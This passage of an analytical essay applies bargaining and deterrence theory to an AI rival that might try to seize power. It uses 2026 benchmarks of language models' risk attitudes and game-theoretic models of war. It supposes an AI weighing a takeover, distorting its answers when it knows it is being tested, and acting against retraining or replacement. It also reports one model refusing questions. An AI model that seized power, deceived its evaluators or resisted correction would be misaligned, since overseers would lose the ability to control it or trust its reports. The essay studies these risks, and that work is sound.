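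Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Risk Aversion in First-Price Auctions Under Exclusion Restrictions*, proved that when bidders may be risk-averse, observed bids alone do not determine both their risk aversion and their valuations. For example, two risk-neutral bidders whose valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100 each bid half their valuation. Two risk-averse bidders whose utility is the square root of their gain, and whose valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $75, each bid two thirds of theirs. Both auctions produce bids spread evenly between $0 and $50, so an observer who saw only the bids could not tell the two pairs apart, however many auctions they watched.

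Adding a third bidder would reveal whether the bidders are risk-neutral or risk-averse. Risk-neutral bidders would then bid two thirds of their valuations, up to about $67, while risk-averse ones would bid four fifths, up to $60. This works only if the third bidder's arrival is unrelated to how much the others value the goods. Guerre and colleagues call such a condition an exclusion restriction. Their main one is that the number of bidders varies for reasons unrelated to valuations, and they show that under it bids do identify the bidders' utility function.

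The deterrer faces a problem with the same structure, but the hidden quantities are the rival's beliefs about its odds and about the peace instead of valuations. The deterrer needs to change something that affects the rival's choice without changing those beliefs.

### Gambles that would tell the rivals apart

Changing the prizes can separate a rival's risk attitude from its beliefs about its chance of winning. Suppose the two sides settle minor disputes by a contest that each wins half the time, and the rival will not accept less than 0.71 of the stock in place of an all-or-nothing contest. The rival could be risk-seeking, valuing each share of the stock at its square, or it could be risk-neutral and wrongly put its chance of winning at 0.71. Now let the loser keep half the stock. The overconfident risk-neutral rival would ask for 0.5 + 0.71 × 0.5 ≈ 0.85 to forgo the contest, while the risk-seeking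 rival would ask for only 0.79, because the square of 0.79 is about the average of 0.25 and 1.

A test with known odds is better still. If a random draw that both sides can verify replaces the contest, the rival has nothing to be overconfident about. Doubt about the deterrer's honesty also distorts the rival's choice less than in a real challenge, where it lowers only the value of peace. In a test, the deterrer provides both the sure amount and the prize, so a rival that thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of receiving what it is owed discounts both by a fifth, and its choice stays the same.

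Even with known odds, a single choice only puts a bound on a rival's risk aversion. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports choices that language models made between portfolios with a stated average return and standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary. The paper assumes that a model values a portfolio with average return μ and standard deviation σ at μ − β(σ² + μ²), where a larger β means more risk aversion. Its illustrative menu offers a 5 per cent return with a standard deviation of 10, or 12 per cent with 20. A model that picks the second shows only that its β is below about 0.017. The twelve models tested have values between 0.003 and 0.011, so all of them would pick the second portfolio. If that portfolio's standard deviation were 35, the threshold would fall to about 0.006, and the models would no longer all make the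 same choice. Buchanan and Foster therefore used between 400 and 680 menus per model and chose them so that return and risk did not rise and fall together.

### The Rethink Priorities benchmark

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), which the research organisation Rethink Priorities released in November, measured certainty equivalents directly. The researchers offered a model either a sure amount or a gamble with even odds of a higher and a lower payoff, and varied the sure amount. In the basic version, the gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing, the sure amount runs from 5 to 15 tokens, and each offer is repeated 50 times. The tokens have no use outside the experiment. The researchers then fitted a curve to the share of times the model took the sure amount, and the certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which that curve crosses 50 per cent.

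The three rivals in the running example would score 5, 10 and 14.1 on this test. In practice, a score of 9.5 also counts as neutral, because the offers change by whole tokens, and a model that prefers the gamble to a sure 9 but accepts a sure 10 gets a score halfway between the two.

The main panel had nine models: Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 from OpenAI, Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google, Llama 4 Maverick from Meta, and four Chinese models (Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2). The researchers also ran fifteen OpenAI models from five generations to look for a trend. Among the full-size ones, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, about halfway between the risk-averse and risk-neutral rivals, to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller models' scores changed less steadily (GPT-5.4 nano scored 7.06, lower than its GPT-4 counterpart),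 but by GPT-5.6 every size was within half a token of neutrality.

Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models are risk-neutral because they calculate the gamble's average payoff and pick the larger number. Several findings fit this explanation. Early models came out closer to neutral when they saw all the offers together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. When the researchers compared older and newer models from seven families, most of the older ones had also calculated the average correctly, but then chose differently because of details in the scenario. Newer models tend to ignore the scenario. Among the answers that followed the average, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35 per cent for GPT-4o to 93 per cent for GPT-5.6.

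If that explanation is right, the trend may be weak evidence about models' taste for risk. It shows how a model responds to odds and payoffs it is given. An AI considering a seizure of power must estimate the odds itself and decide what success would be worth to its own goals. A model that treats the number of tokens as its utility could still have a very different utility function over computing capacity.

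The trend also has exceptions. On purely numerical gambles, Llama 4 and GLM-5.2 are more cautious than their predecessors. The largest exception is Claude Opus 5, which was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios, while most other models stayed close to neutral in nearly all of them.

Opus 5 is also the least stable of the four leading models. Its certainty equivalent varied by 0.31 tokens when the researchers repeated the same question, against less than 0.04 for GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Opus 5's certainty equivalent moved by as much as 1.46 tokens when they changed how they presented the offers. One sentence in the study describes Opus 5 as "substantially more stable than the other models", but the figures are spreads, so a larger number means less stability, as the appendix correctly states.

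### Caution that may not be risk aversion

Opus 5 was most cautious in scenarios about its own standing, such as its autonomy, influence, energy and computing power. In one, it could choose a framework that let it make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or a gamble with even odds of 80 or 10. The gamble's average is 45, yet Opus 5 chose the sure 14. It explained that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake, and that a framework liable to errors was bad to work under. In the same scenario with a sure figure of 34, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 calculated the average of 45 and gambled.

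A choice like this gives a low certainty equivalent, but if the stated reasons are the real ones, the choice has little to do with risk. An agent that does not want more autonomy will turn down a gamble over autonomy whatever the shape of its utility curve. The researchers warn, however, that a model's account of its reasoning may not match what drove the choice. The distinction matters for deterrence because good enough odds will lead a rival to attack if it was holding back out of dislike for risk, but not if it does not want the prize.

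Claude Opus 5.5 raises another problem because it often refused to choose, and a refusal doesn't reveal a model's risk attitude. It turned down every question about tokens for itself, and refused the autonomy scenario 89 per cent of the time when the gamble came first but only 1 per cent when the sure option did. Risk aversion should not depend so heavily on which option comes first. Mikaelson and colleagues describe the refusals in their introduction as more extreme risk aversion, but later suggest that Opus 5.5 was reacting to the wording.

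### Risk aversion that grows with the stakes

The basic test uses small amounts of something worthless. In a separate experiment, the researchers offered models gambles over dollars, with average payoffs from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average. The researchers measured how much of the average a model would give up to avoid the gamble.

| Model | Given up at $10 | Given up at $10 million |
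|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10 per cent | about 24 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5 per cent | about 15 per cent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5 per cent | about 15 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 | about 0 per cent | about 8 per cent |
| Qwen3-8B, Llama 4 Maverick | under 4 per cent either way | under 4 per cent either way |

A rival with the square-root curve would give up 6.7 per cent at every level, because its caution depends on the proportions of a gamble and not on its size. At $10 million, all four leading models are more cautious than that, including GPT-5.6, which had looked almost perfectly risk-neutral when the prize was tokens. A deterrer that had tested GPT-5.6 only on tokens, or only at $10, would have misjudged its caution at $10 million.

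Mikaelson and colleagues do not know why the leading models behave this way and the two smaller ones do not. The models may be reproducing human behaviour from their training data, since people also grow more cautious as real stakes rise. Or safety training may have taught them to take more care when the stakes are higher. If they are imitating people, they have few human examples of decisions with stakes as high as a bid to seize power. If safety training is the cause, it might make them very cautious about such a bid, but only if it still governs their behaviour when they are considering something their developers forbid.

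The models' choices also depended on what the tokens stood for. When the researchers said that more tokens would mean more GPU cores (the chips AI models run on) for the model itself, Opus 5's certainty equivalent fell by about half a token and Kimi K3's by 0.3. The other models showed no reliable change. Across all the versions in which tokens had a consequence, 20 of 42 valid comparisons showed a reliable shift, 18 of them towards caution. No model received any real cores, so the models were responding to a description.

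### What even odds and imaginary prizes leave out

Every gamble in the benchmark has even odds, a limit that Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge. This matters for deterrence because a rival attacking a well-defended deterrer would have only a small chance of winning. People do not weight probabilities in proportion to their size, and models may not either. A rival could be risk-neutral at even odds and still treat a 0.1 chance of taking everything as though it were 0.2, which would double the share needed to keep it peaceful from 0.1 to 0.2.

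The benchmark also does not separate dislike of risk from the diminishing usefulness of extra tokens. A model may take the guaranteed tokens because it dislikes gambling or because it has little use for more than a few. If a rival is cautious only because it can't use much computing capacity, a new technology that lets it use more could remove that caution.

Finally, most of the choices are hypothetical, and the researchers do not claim that answers about lotteries predict how an AI agent will act. Models can often tell when they are being tested, and a rival might deliberately distort its answers.

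### Other measurements of AI models

Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve of their models were risk-averse, whereas the newest models in the Rethink Priorities study were risk-neutral. These results conflict less than they seem to. Buchanan and Foster's models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, and several, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, were already old. Early models in the Rethink Priorities tests were also more cautious when they had to answer without reasoning. Buchanan and Foster's questions were about investments, the one subject on which even GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash became cautious.

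The models Buchanan and Foster tested ranked portfolios consistently, but how strongly they preferred one to another depended on how the options were presented. When both options were the same portfolio, most models strongly favoured one of the two labels. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others changed a model's odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Buchanan and Foster cancelled the effect of position by asking each question twice with the labels swapped. A deterrer watching a rival's behaviour in the world can't repeat a situation with the options swapped.

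In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to separate beliefs from preferences by collecting a danger rating along with each decision. Six models and 100 people flew a simulated drone through wind, graded the urgency of hospital patients and allocated an investment portfolio. In each task they rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. If two agents rate the danger the same but act differently, they differ in risk attitude. An agent that acts boldly because it underestimates the danger will instead give lower ratings.

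Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the drone ranking agreed only weakly with the others, and a deterrer extrapolating between the drone task and the others would have badly misjudged one model in six. The method also measures risk attitude less precisely than a certainty equivalent would, because a triage decision also depends on how much worse it is to neglect a patient than to overtreat one. It also relies on honest danger ratings, which a rival, unlike a tested model, has reason to falsify.

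A model may state consistent preferences without acting on them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. A utility ranking fitted to some of each model's choices predicted the rest with 94 per cent accuracy on average. But the paper's subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap", meaning that these stated preferences may not motivate the models.

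In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave language models 24 different sets of priorities to follow, had them answer 15 standard questionnaires and tests, and then had them play three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. Preferences estimated from the questionnaires did not consistently predict play, but behavioural models fitted to one game had some predictive value for the others. These preferences concerned fairness, other players' payoffs and the environment, so the result applies to risk only by analogy.

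Preferences are hard to infer from any rival's play, however, because a move also reflects what the player expects the other side to do, how far ahead it plans, and how often it makes mistakes. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate preferences together with features such as short-sightedness and occasional random choices, so that they don't mistake an error for a preference. A deterrer could do the same by watching a rival in minor disputes. If the analogy holds, this evidence would be more informative than the rival's answers to questions about lotteries, though it would still fit several explanations.

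### Stakes that no test can offer

A much more capable rival's risk attitude is harder to infer, and better experiments would not solve this. An agent that cares about its total holdings looks almost risk-neutral in any small gamble, whatever its attitude to large ones. Suppose each of the three rivals holds half the stock and faces a fair coin flip that adds or removes a given amount.

| Amount at stake in the coin flip | Risk-averse: pays to avoid the flip | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking: pays to take the flip |
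|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 of the stock | 0.5 per cent of the amount | 0 | 1 per cent of the amount |
| 0.10 of the stock | 5 per cent | 0 | 10 per cent |
| 0.50 of the stock | 50 per cent | 0 | 41 per cent |

When a hundredth of the stock is at stake, the rivals' answers are within about 1 per cent of risk neutrality, even though these rivals need very different threats to deter them. A difference that small is lost in choices that vary by more than that from one phrasing to the next. The differences become easy to measure only when a large part of the stock is at stake. A deterrer can't run that test, because offering a rival a real coin flip for the whole stock means accepting an even chance of losing it.

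A defender could extend the utility curve it measured at lower stakes, but the result depends on which curve it picks. At $10 million, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 15 per cent of a gamble's average payoff to avoid the risk. On a gamble of the same proportions, a rival with a logarithmic utility curve would give up 13.4 per cent. A rival with the curve 1 − e^(−2.26x) would give up the same share if the gamble was between a quarter and three quarters of the stock, so no choice between that gamble and a sure amount would distinguish the two rivals. But the logarithmic curve falls without limit as holdings approach zero, so the first rival would never accept any chance of losing everything, however small. The other curve stays finite at zero, and the second rival would attack unless challenges failed at least 24 per cent of the time. The benchmark could not have detected this difference,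 because its dollar gambles never included total loss. Their worst result was half the average.

The measurements are most useful for setting a prior. None of the nine models came close to the risk-seeking rival's score of 14.1 tokens. The highest score in the basic test was 10.44, from Llama 4 Maverick when it chose for itself. If a superintelligence were trained like today's models, a deterrer would have some reason to put most of its probability on neutrality or caution. The split between them would depend on the developer, since OpenAI's models have moved towards neutrality and Anthropic's Opus models have not. But the evidence against risk-seeking comes from small, imaginary prizes, where a risk-seeking rival that cared about its total holdings would also have looked neutral, so the deterrer has no good reason to set the probability of a risk-seeking rival near zero.

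## Setting a threat or an offer when only the odds of each type are known

The deterrer can estimate the odds of each type of rival from behaviour and tests, and it has to choose its threats and offers on that basis. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.3 to a risk-averse rival, 0.5 to a risk-neutral one and 0.2 to a risk-seeking one. It then faces a risk-return tradeoff. A generous offer would satisfy all three types, but the rival would probably have accepted less, and a smaller offer might lead to war.

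Fearon introduces the tradeoff with a state that seizes part of a disputed territory and waits to see whether its opponent fights. Seizing more territory gains more if the opponent gives way, but it makes war more likely. He lists several wars that people have explained as misjudgments of an opponent's willingness to fight. In 1941, Japan's leaders misjudged whether the United States would fight a long war over the South Pacific. North Korea misjudged whether the United States would defend South Korea, and the United States then misjudged whether China would defend North Korea. Fearon's model shows that states may go to war even when they agree about their relative strength, because a state can know its opponent's strength exactly without knowing how much the opponent minds fighting. The historian Geoffrey Blainey had argued that war between such states is very unlikely.

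### Deriving the best offer

Suppose the deterrer can make one offer, a share s of the stock, and the rival either accepts it or fights. The deterrer does not know the rival's reservation share. F(s) is the probability that the reservation share is s or less, so it is also the probability that the rival accepts. The density f(s) measures how quickly that probability grows as the offer rises. If the deterrer adds 0.01 to its offer, the chance of acceptance rises by about 0.01 × f(s). W is what war is worth to the deterrer, on a scale where the whole stock is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0. The deterrer is risk-neutral, so it wants the highest average result:

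F(s) × (1 − s) + (1 − F(s)) × W

It keeps 1 − s if the rival accepts and gets W if the rival fights. At the best offer, a small increase neither raises nor lowers this average, which gives the condition

f(s) × (1 − s − W) = F(s)

The left side is the gain from offering slightly more. The increase wins over some rivals that would otherwise have fought, in proportion to f(s), and the deterrer gets 1 − s instead of W with each of them. The right side is the loss from also giving the increase to rivals that would have accepted the old offer, which make up a fraction F(s) of the possibilities. If the left side is larger, the deterrer should raise its offer.

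Fearon derives the same condition in another notation, for a state that demands a share 1 − s and does not know its opponent's cost of fighting. He proves that there is only one best offer if F(s)/f(s) does not fall as the offer rises, which is true of many common distributions.

For example, suppose the deterrer thinks that every reservation share from 0.16 to 0.63 is equally likely, and that war is worth 0.3 to it. Then f(s) is 1/0.47 and F(s) is (s − 0.16)/0.47. The condition becomes 0.7 − s = s − 0.16, so the best offer is 0.43, which carries a 43 per cent chance of war. Each time the value of war falls by 0.1, the best offer rises by 0.05. Once war is worth about −0.1 or less, the best offer is 0.63, which removes the risk of war.

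Fearon also proves that if the side making the offer would lose little by fighting, its best offer always carries some risk of war. In his model, the toughest opponent loses nothing by fighting. An offer just large enough to keep the peace with that opponent saves the side making it only its own losses from war, and if those are small, the saving does not justify conceding as much to every weaker opponent.

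### One offer for three possible rivals

In the running example, a challenge has a 0.4 chance of success, and the rival's reservation share is 0.16, 0.40 or 0.63. An offer between two of these values gives up more than the lower one without satisfying any additional type, so the deterrer has only three offers to compare. The deterrer wins a war with probability 0.6, so W is 0.6 minus its cost of fighting.

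| Offer | Chance that the rival accepts | Average result if war is worth 0.5 | If war is worth 0.3 | If war is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.46 | −0.45 |
| 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| 0.63 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

At W = 0.3, the deterrer does best with the middle offer, which carries a 20 per cent chance of war. That war would be avoidable, since the deterrer would concede up to 0.70 rather than fight and the risk-seeking rival would accept 0.63. The deterrer runs the risk anyway because an offer large enough for the risk-seeking rival would give 0.23 more to the other two types, which together have a probability of 0.8. At W = 0.5, it does best to offer only 0.16 and accept a 70 per cent chance of war. Part of that risk arises because the deterrer will concede no more than 0.5, which leaves no possible bargain with a risk-seeking rival.

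Moving from 0.40 to 0.63 is worthwhile only if war is bad enough. If the rival has a 0.2 probability of being risk-seeking, W must be below −0.56. A negative W means the deterrer would rather hand over the whole stock peacefully than fight. Few territorial disputes between states meet this condition, but a war that could kill much of the population might.

The same comparison gives the probability of a risk-seeking rival at which the largest offer becomes the best one. That probability is 0.232 / (0.6 − W), where 0.232 is the unrounded gap between the two offers.

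| Value of war to the deterrer | Probability of a risk-seeking rival above which 0.63 is the best offer |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 77 per cent |
| 0 | 39 per cent |
| −1 | 15 per cent |
| −10 | 2 per cent |

Small probabilities matter more when war is worse. At W = −10, a deterrer makes the wrong offer if it treats a 3 per cent chance that the rival is risk-seeking as zero.

The shape of the prior matters as well as its range. When every reservation share between 0.16 and 0.63 was equally likely, full safety was worthwhile at W = −0.1. With three types, it becomes worthwhile only at W = −0.56, because the deterrer has to raise its offer by 0.23 to win over any more rivals, and that increase wins over only one rival in five.

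These figures also assume that the share the deterrer concedes does not make the rival stronger. Fearon suggests that this assumption may have failed between Finland and the Soviet Union in 1939, because the Finns feared that Stalin would use any islands they ceded as leverage for further demands. Conceding computing capacity poses the same problem. If conceding 0.40 of the stock raised the rival's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.5, the risk-neutral rival would want 0.50, and the offer would satisfy only the risk-averse one. Fearon adds that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer sharply shifts the military odds. A deterrer may be able to avoid such a shift by handing over chips a few at a time.

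### How much defence to buy

With threats, the deterrer spends money on defence instead of giving up a share of the stock. Suppose the rival holds half the stock and would lose all of it in a failed challenge. The chances of failure that deter each type are then 0.29, 0.50 and 0.75. Assume also that the deterrer loses 1 if a challenge succeeds and nothing if it fails, and that defence that makes a challenge fail with probability q costs 0.4q.

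| Chance that a challenge fails | Rivals that attack | Cost of defence | Average loss from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All three | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.29 | Risk-neutral and risk-seeking | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | Risk-seeking | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | None | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

Defences of 0.50 and 0.75 have the same total expected cost when the rival has a 0.2 probability of being risk-seeking. The stronger defence costs an extra 0.10, but it prevents an attack that would succeed half the time, which saves an expected loss of 0.10. If the probability is above 0.2, the deterrer should choose the stronger defence.

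Any defence between 0.50 and 0.75 is worse than either. At 0.60 the total is 0.32, because the risk-seeking rival still attacks. Above 0.50, each further 0.01 of defence costs 0.004 and saves only 0.002 on average, until the defence reaches 0.75 and that rival no longer attacks. Below 0.50, spending more always lowers the total, since at least 70 per cent of rivals attack there and each 0.01 of defence saves 0.007 or more.

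The two best defences give the deterrer the same average loss but differ in risk. With the stronger one, it loses 0.30 for certain. With the weaker one, it loses 0.20 with probability 0.9 and 1.20 with probability 0.1, when a risk-seeking rival attacks and wins. A risk-averse deterrer would therefore choose the stronger defence even if the probability of a risk-seeking rival were somewhat below 0.2.

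The threshold of 0.2 depends on the cost of a successful challenge and the cost of defence. If a successful challenge cost 10 instead of 1, the deterrer should prepare for the risk-seeking rival once its probability passed 0.02. Steeply rising defence costs raise the threshold. Suppose each halving of the rival's chance of success costs 0.2, so that going from 0.50 to 0.75 costs as much as going from 0 to 0.50. The deterrer should then prepare for the risk-seeking rival only if its probability is above 0.4. Rising costs seem more realistic, since defenders usually fix the easiest weaknesses first.

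If the rival doubts both the punishment and the safety of the peace, as in the earlier calculation, the chances of failure needed to deter the three types rise to 0.67, 0.80 and 0.91. The deterrer's average loss is then 0.36 if it stops the first two types and 0.37 if it stops all three. The doubts increase the loss from deterring every type, but they only raise the probability at which the deterrer should prepare for a risk-seeking rival from 0.20 to 0.23.

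With offers at W = 0.3, a deterrer would need to be 77 per cent sure that its rival is risk-seeking before offering the larger share such a rival requires. With threats, it would need to be only 20 per cent sure before adding the extra defence. The extra defence uses up 0.10 and prevents an attack that would lose the deterrer 0.50 on average. The extra share gives up 0.23 and prevents a war that is only 0.07 worse for the deterrer than conceding the larger share. In this example, a deterrer that suspects its rival is risk-seeking should therefore strengthen its defences before it raises its offer.

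### When the rival can make a counteroffer

Fearon's model ends after one offer, so a refusal always means war. In real disputes, the side that receives a poor offer can ask for a better one. Powell's 1996 and 1999 models allowed for this by letting the two sides take turns making offers for as long as they liked. The tradeoff remained because a dissatisfied state that received too small an offer went to war at once without making a counteroffer.

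Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, attribute Powell's result to the timing in his model, where a state can go to war only in a round in which the other side makes the offer. When the dissatisfied state makes an offer, its opponent knows that the state cannot attack until the next round and can hold out for very good terms. Leventoğlu and Tarar's graphs assume even odds of victory, a cost of war of 0.2 to each side and a present share of 0.1 for the dissatisfied state, which here represents the rival. War is worth 0.3 to this rival. If it values a payoff next round at half the same payoff now, its own best proposal in Powell's model asks for only 0.2, so it has no reason to wait to make a counteroffer.

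Leventoğlu and Tarar changed the rule so that either side can go to war in any round. Suppose, keeping their other numbers, that the rival's cost of war is either 0.1 or 0.3, so that war is worth either 0.4 or 0.2 to it. If the deterrer could make only one offer, it would offer 0.4 if the probability that the rival's cost is low were at least 0.4. Otherwise it would offer 0.2 and risk a war. With more rounds, a low-cost rival can refuse 0.2 and wait. It keeps its present share of 0.1 for one more round and can then get as much as 0.7, the most that the deterrer would concede. If it gets 0.7, waiting is at least as good as fighting when its discount factor, the present value of 1 received a round later, is at least 0.5. For such a rival there are equilibria (patterns of behaviour in which neither side gains by changing its own behaviour alone) in which war never happens.

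Some historical cases support the idea that states haggle. In the Agadir crisis of 1911, Germany first demanded the whole of the French Congo in return for accepting a French protectorate over Morocco, then settled for considerably less without a fight. The six-nation talks over North Korea's nuclear programme went through several offers and counteroffers from 2003 until an agreement in February 2007.

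Equilibria with a risk of war still exist at every discount factor, and at high discount factors there are also peaceful ones. Leventoğlu and Tarar argue that the peaceful equilibria are more plausible when the rival is patient. A very patient low-cost rival would fight only if it expected no later agreement to be better than war, since even a small gain would be worth a short wait. But the deterrer has reason to prefer the risky equilibrium when the low-cost rival is unlikely. In the peaceful equilibria, the deterrer's opening offer has to match what the rival could get by waiting, which is 0.40 at a discount factor of 0.5 and 0.64 at 0.9. The high-cost rival gets the same amount, although war is worth only 0.2 to it.

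Leventoğlu and Tarar conclude that private information causes war mainly when something makes the dissatisfied side impatient, such as leaders' expectation of losing office, slow communication, or an opponent that grows stronger during the talks. A superintelligence could exchange offers very quickly, which shortens the wait and favours peace. But it might expect its developers to retrain or replace it, or the deterrer's defences to improve every month, and then it would lose by waiting however fast the messages travelled. Patience also helps only if both sides would accept some agreement. In the running example, a deterrer that values war at more than 0.37 will never concede the 0.63 that the risk-seeking rival requires.

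### What holds under any bargaining procedure

Since changing the order of moves can create peaceful outcomes, a result from one model may depend on that model's rules. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) looked for results that hold under any rules. They used the revelation principle, a theorem from economics which states that any outcome rational parties reach under some procedure is one they could also reach under a simpler procedure, in which each party reports its private information and has no reason to lie. Studying these simpler procedures therefore covers every possible sequence of offers, threats and mediation. Fey and Ramsay assume that agreements are voluntary, meaning that either side can always fight instead of accepting a settlement that is worse for it than war.

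A state may be uncertain about a rival's cost of war or about its strength. Britain in the 1930s knew roughly how well armed Germany was but did not know how far Hitler would go. Egypt and Syria in 1973 had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

When only the costs of war are private, Fey and Ramsay show that some procedure can always guarantee peace. An arbitrator could give each side a share equal to its chance of winning a war, and neither side would do better by refusing, because fighting has costs. But any procedure that guarantees peace must give every type of a given side the same settlement on average. If types that mind war less received more, the other types would imitate them, because doing so would carry no risk of war. So whenever a more determined type expects to do better than a less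 determined one, there must be some chance of war.

This result explains how Leventoğlu and Tarar's peaceful equilibria work. Haggling does not reveal the rival's type to the deterrer, which gives both types the same terms. The result also let Fey and Ramsay correct Leventoğlu and Tarar's conjecture that, when both sides have many possible costs, they would eventually agree on a division that matched their military odds. Fey and Ramsay confirm the division but show that, if costs can be as low as zero, peace requires the parties to agree on it in the first round.

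When strength is the private information, peace is harder to secure. Suppose the rival knows its chance of winning a war, while the deterrer thinks any figure from 0.2 to 0.8 is equally likely. To keep the strongest rival peaceful, the deterrer must give it a share of what is in dispute equal to 0.8 minus its cost of war. Weaker rivals can pretend to be the strongest, so the deterrer must give them the same share. If it chooses war instead, it wins half the time on average. When the two sides' costs of war add up to less than 0.3, the deterrer does better by fighting, and no procedure can guarantee peace. Above 0.3 some procedure can guarantee it, but a single take-it-or-leave-it offer from the deterrer leads to certain peace only if the costs add up to at least 0.6. Fey and Ramsay note that an outsider could make up a shortfall, which would be 0.2 if the costs added up to 0.1.

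The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 shows how private knowledge of strength can prevent a settlement. According to Fearon, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. Russia rejected repeated offers of compromise because it thought Japan would have to settle for less.

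Baliga and Sjöström (2024) conclude more strongly in *Causes of War* that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when information about the balance of power is unequal. Fey and Ramsay's version holds only when the losses from war are small enough, and a war with a superintelligence might bring large losses to both sides.

Parties may not use a peaceful procedure even when one exists. *Crisis Bargaining without Mediation* (Leventoğlu 2011) examines what happens when one side is powerful enough to choose the procedure. If the other side's cost of war is private, the powerful side always chooses terms that produce the risk-return tradeoff. It could accept arbitration and be safe, but it expects to gain more by offering less and risking a refusal. The tradeoff also appears if the other side's private information is its own strength. If only the powerful side knows the military odds, the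 tradeoff disappears, but war can still break out because that side runs a risk of war to convince the other that it is strong. A deterrer that sets the terms therefore chooses to face the tradeoff. If the superintelligence set them, the deterrer would be responding to the offer.

### Risk attitude as a hidden cost of war

Both sides are risk-neutral in all of these models, so applying them to a rival whose risk attitude is unknown is an inference. There is good reason to treat risk attitude like a private cost, because it changes the share the rival will accept but not the odds of victory or the value of war to the deterrer, whereas hidden strength would change both of those.

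For given odds, each risk attitude is equivalent to some cost of fighting for a risk-neutral rival. A risk-neutral rival with a chance p of winning and a cost c of fighting accepts any share of at least p − c. A risk-averse rival with a 0.4 chance of winning accepts 0.16, so it behaves like a risk-neutral rival with a cost of 0.24. The risk-seeking rival wants 0.63, so it behaves as if its cost were −0.23, as if it gained something from the war itself.

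| Chance that the challenge succeeds | Equivalent cost of war: risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | −0.23 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0 | −0.09 |

Unlike a real cost of war, these figures change with the odds, so a deterrer that improves its defences must recalculate them. The order of the three rivals never changes. This fits another result of Fey and Ramsay, that under any procedure a type with a higher cost of war is never more likely to fight than a type with a lower one.

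The negative figures matter because Fey and Ramsay assume that the cost of war is never negative. Their arbitrator gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning, so the rival would get 0.40. The risk-averse and risk-neutral rivals would accept that, but the risk-seeking one would fight. To guarantee peace, the arbitrator would have to give every rival 0.63. The deterrer would agree to that only if war was worth 0.37 or less to it, which means its cost of fighting would have to be at least 0.23. The risk-seeking rival would accept 0.40, however, if fighting itself reduced its utility by 0.24.

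Risk attitude differs from a cost in that a rival that likes gambles will accept one in place of a share. Suppose the deterrer lets the rival choose between a sure 0.17 of the stock and a random draw that gives it the whole stock with probability 0.41 and otherwise nothing. The risk-averse rival prefers the sure share, and the other two types prefer the draw. All three do slightly better than they would in a war, so none of them fights. The deterrer keeps 0.66 of the stock on average, compared with the 0.54 it could expect from its best single offer at W = 0.3. If both sides could be held to the result, the risk-return tradeoff would disappear.

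It is difficult to hold both sides to the result of the draw. A rival that loses has nothing left and still has a 0.4 chance of winning a war, so it attacks. A deterrer that loses would have to hand over everything, even though war is worth 0.3 to it. Fey and Ramsay's condition that agreements be voluntary rules out such a draw for this reason. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars among themselves by allocating construction contracts by lottery. Presumably no single contract was worth a war to the family that lost it. But small draws save the deterrer little, because a risk-seeking rival behaves almost as if it were risk-neutral when the stakes are small.

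A deterrer is also likely to be unsure of a superintelligence's strength, in which case the more pessimistic results about private strength apply. The rival may then refuse or attack because its odds are good, not because it has a taste for risk. Leaders seem to be poor at considering that possibility. Fearon writes that statesmen often revise their view of an opponent's determination during a crisis, but that he knows of no clear case in which they took an opponent's firmness as a sign that it was militarily stronger than they had thought. A deterrer that made the same mistake would raise its estimate of the rival's taste for risk and keep trusting defences that the rival already knew how to defeat.

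## Setting a threat without trustworthy odds

So far, the right level of defence has depended on the deterrer's prior, such as probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 that the rival is risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. For a superintelligence, those numbers may be little better than guesses. Measurements of current AI models' risk attitudes come from small or imaginary prizes, and a rival that knows the deterrer is learning from its behaviour can mislead the deterrer.

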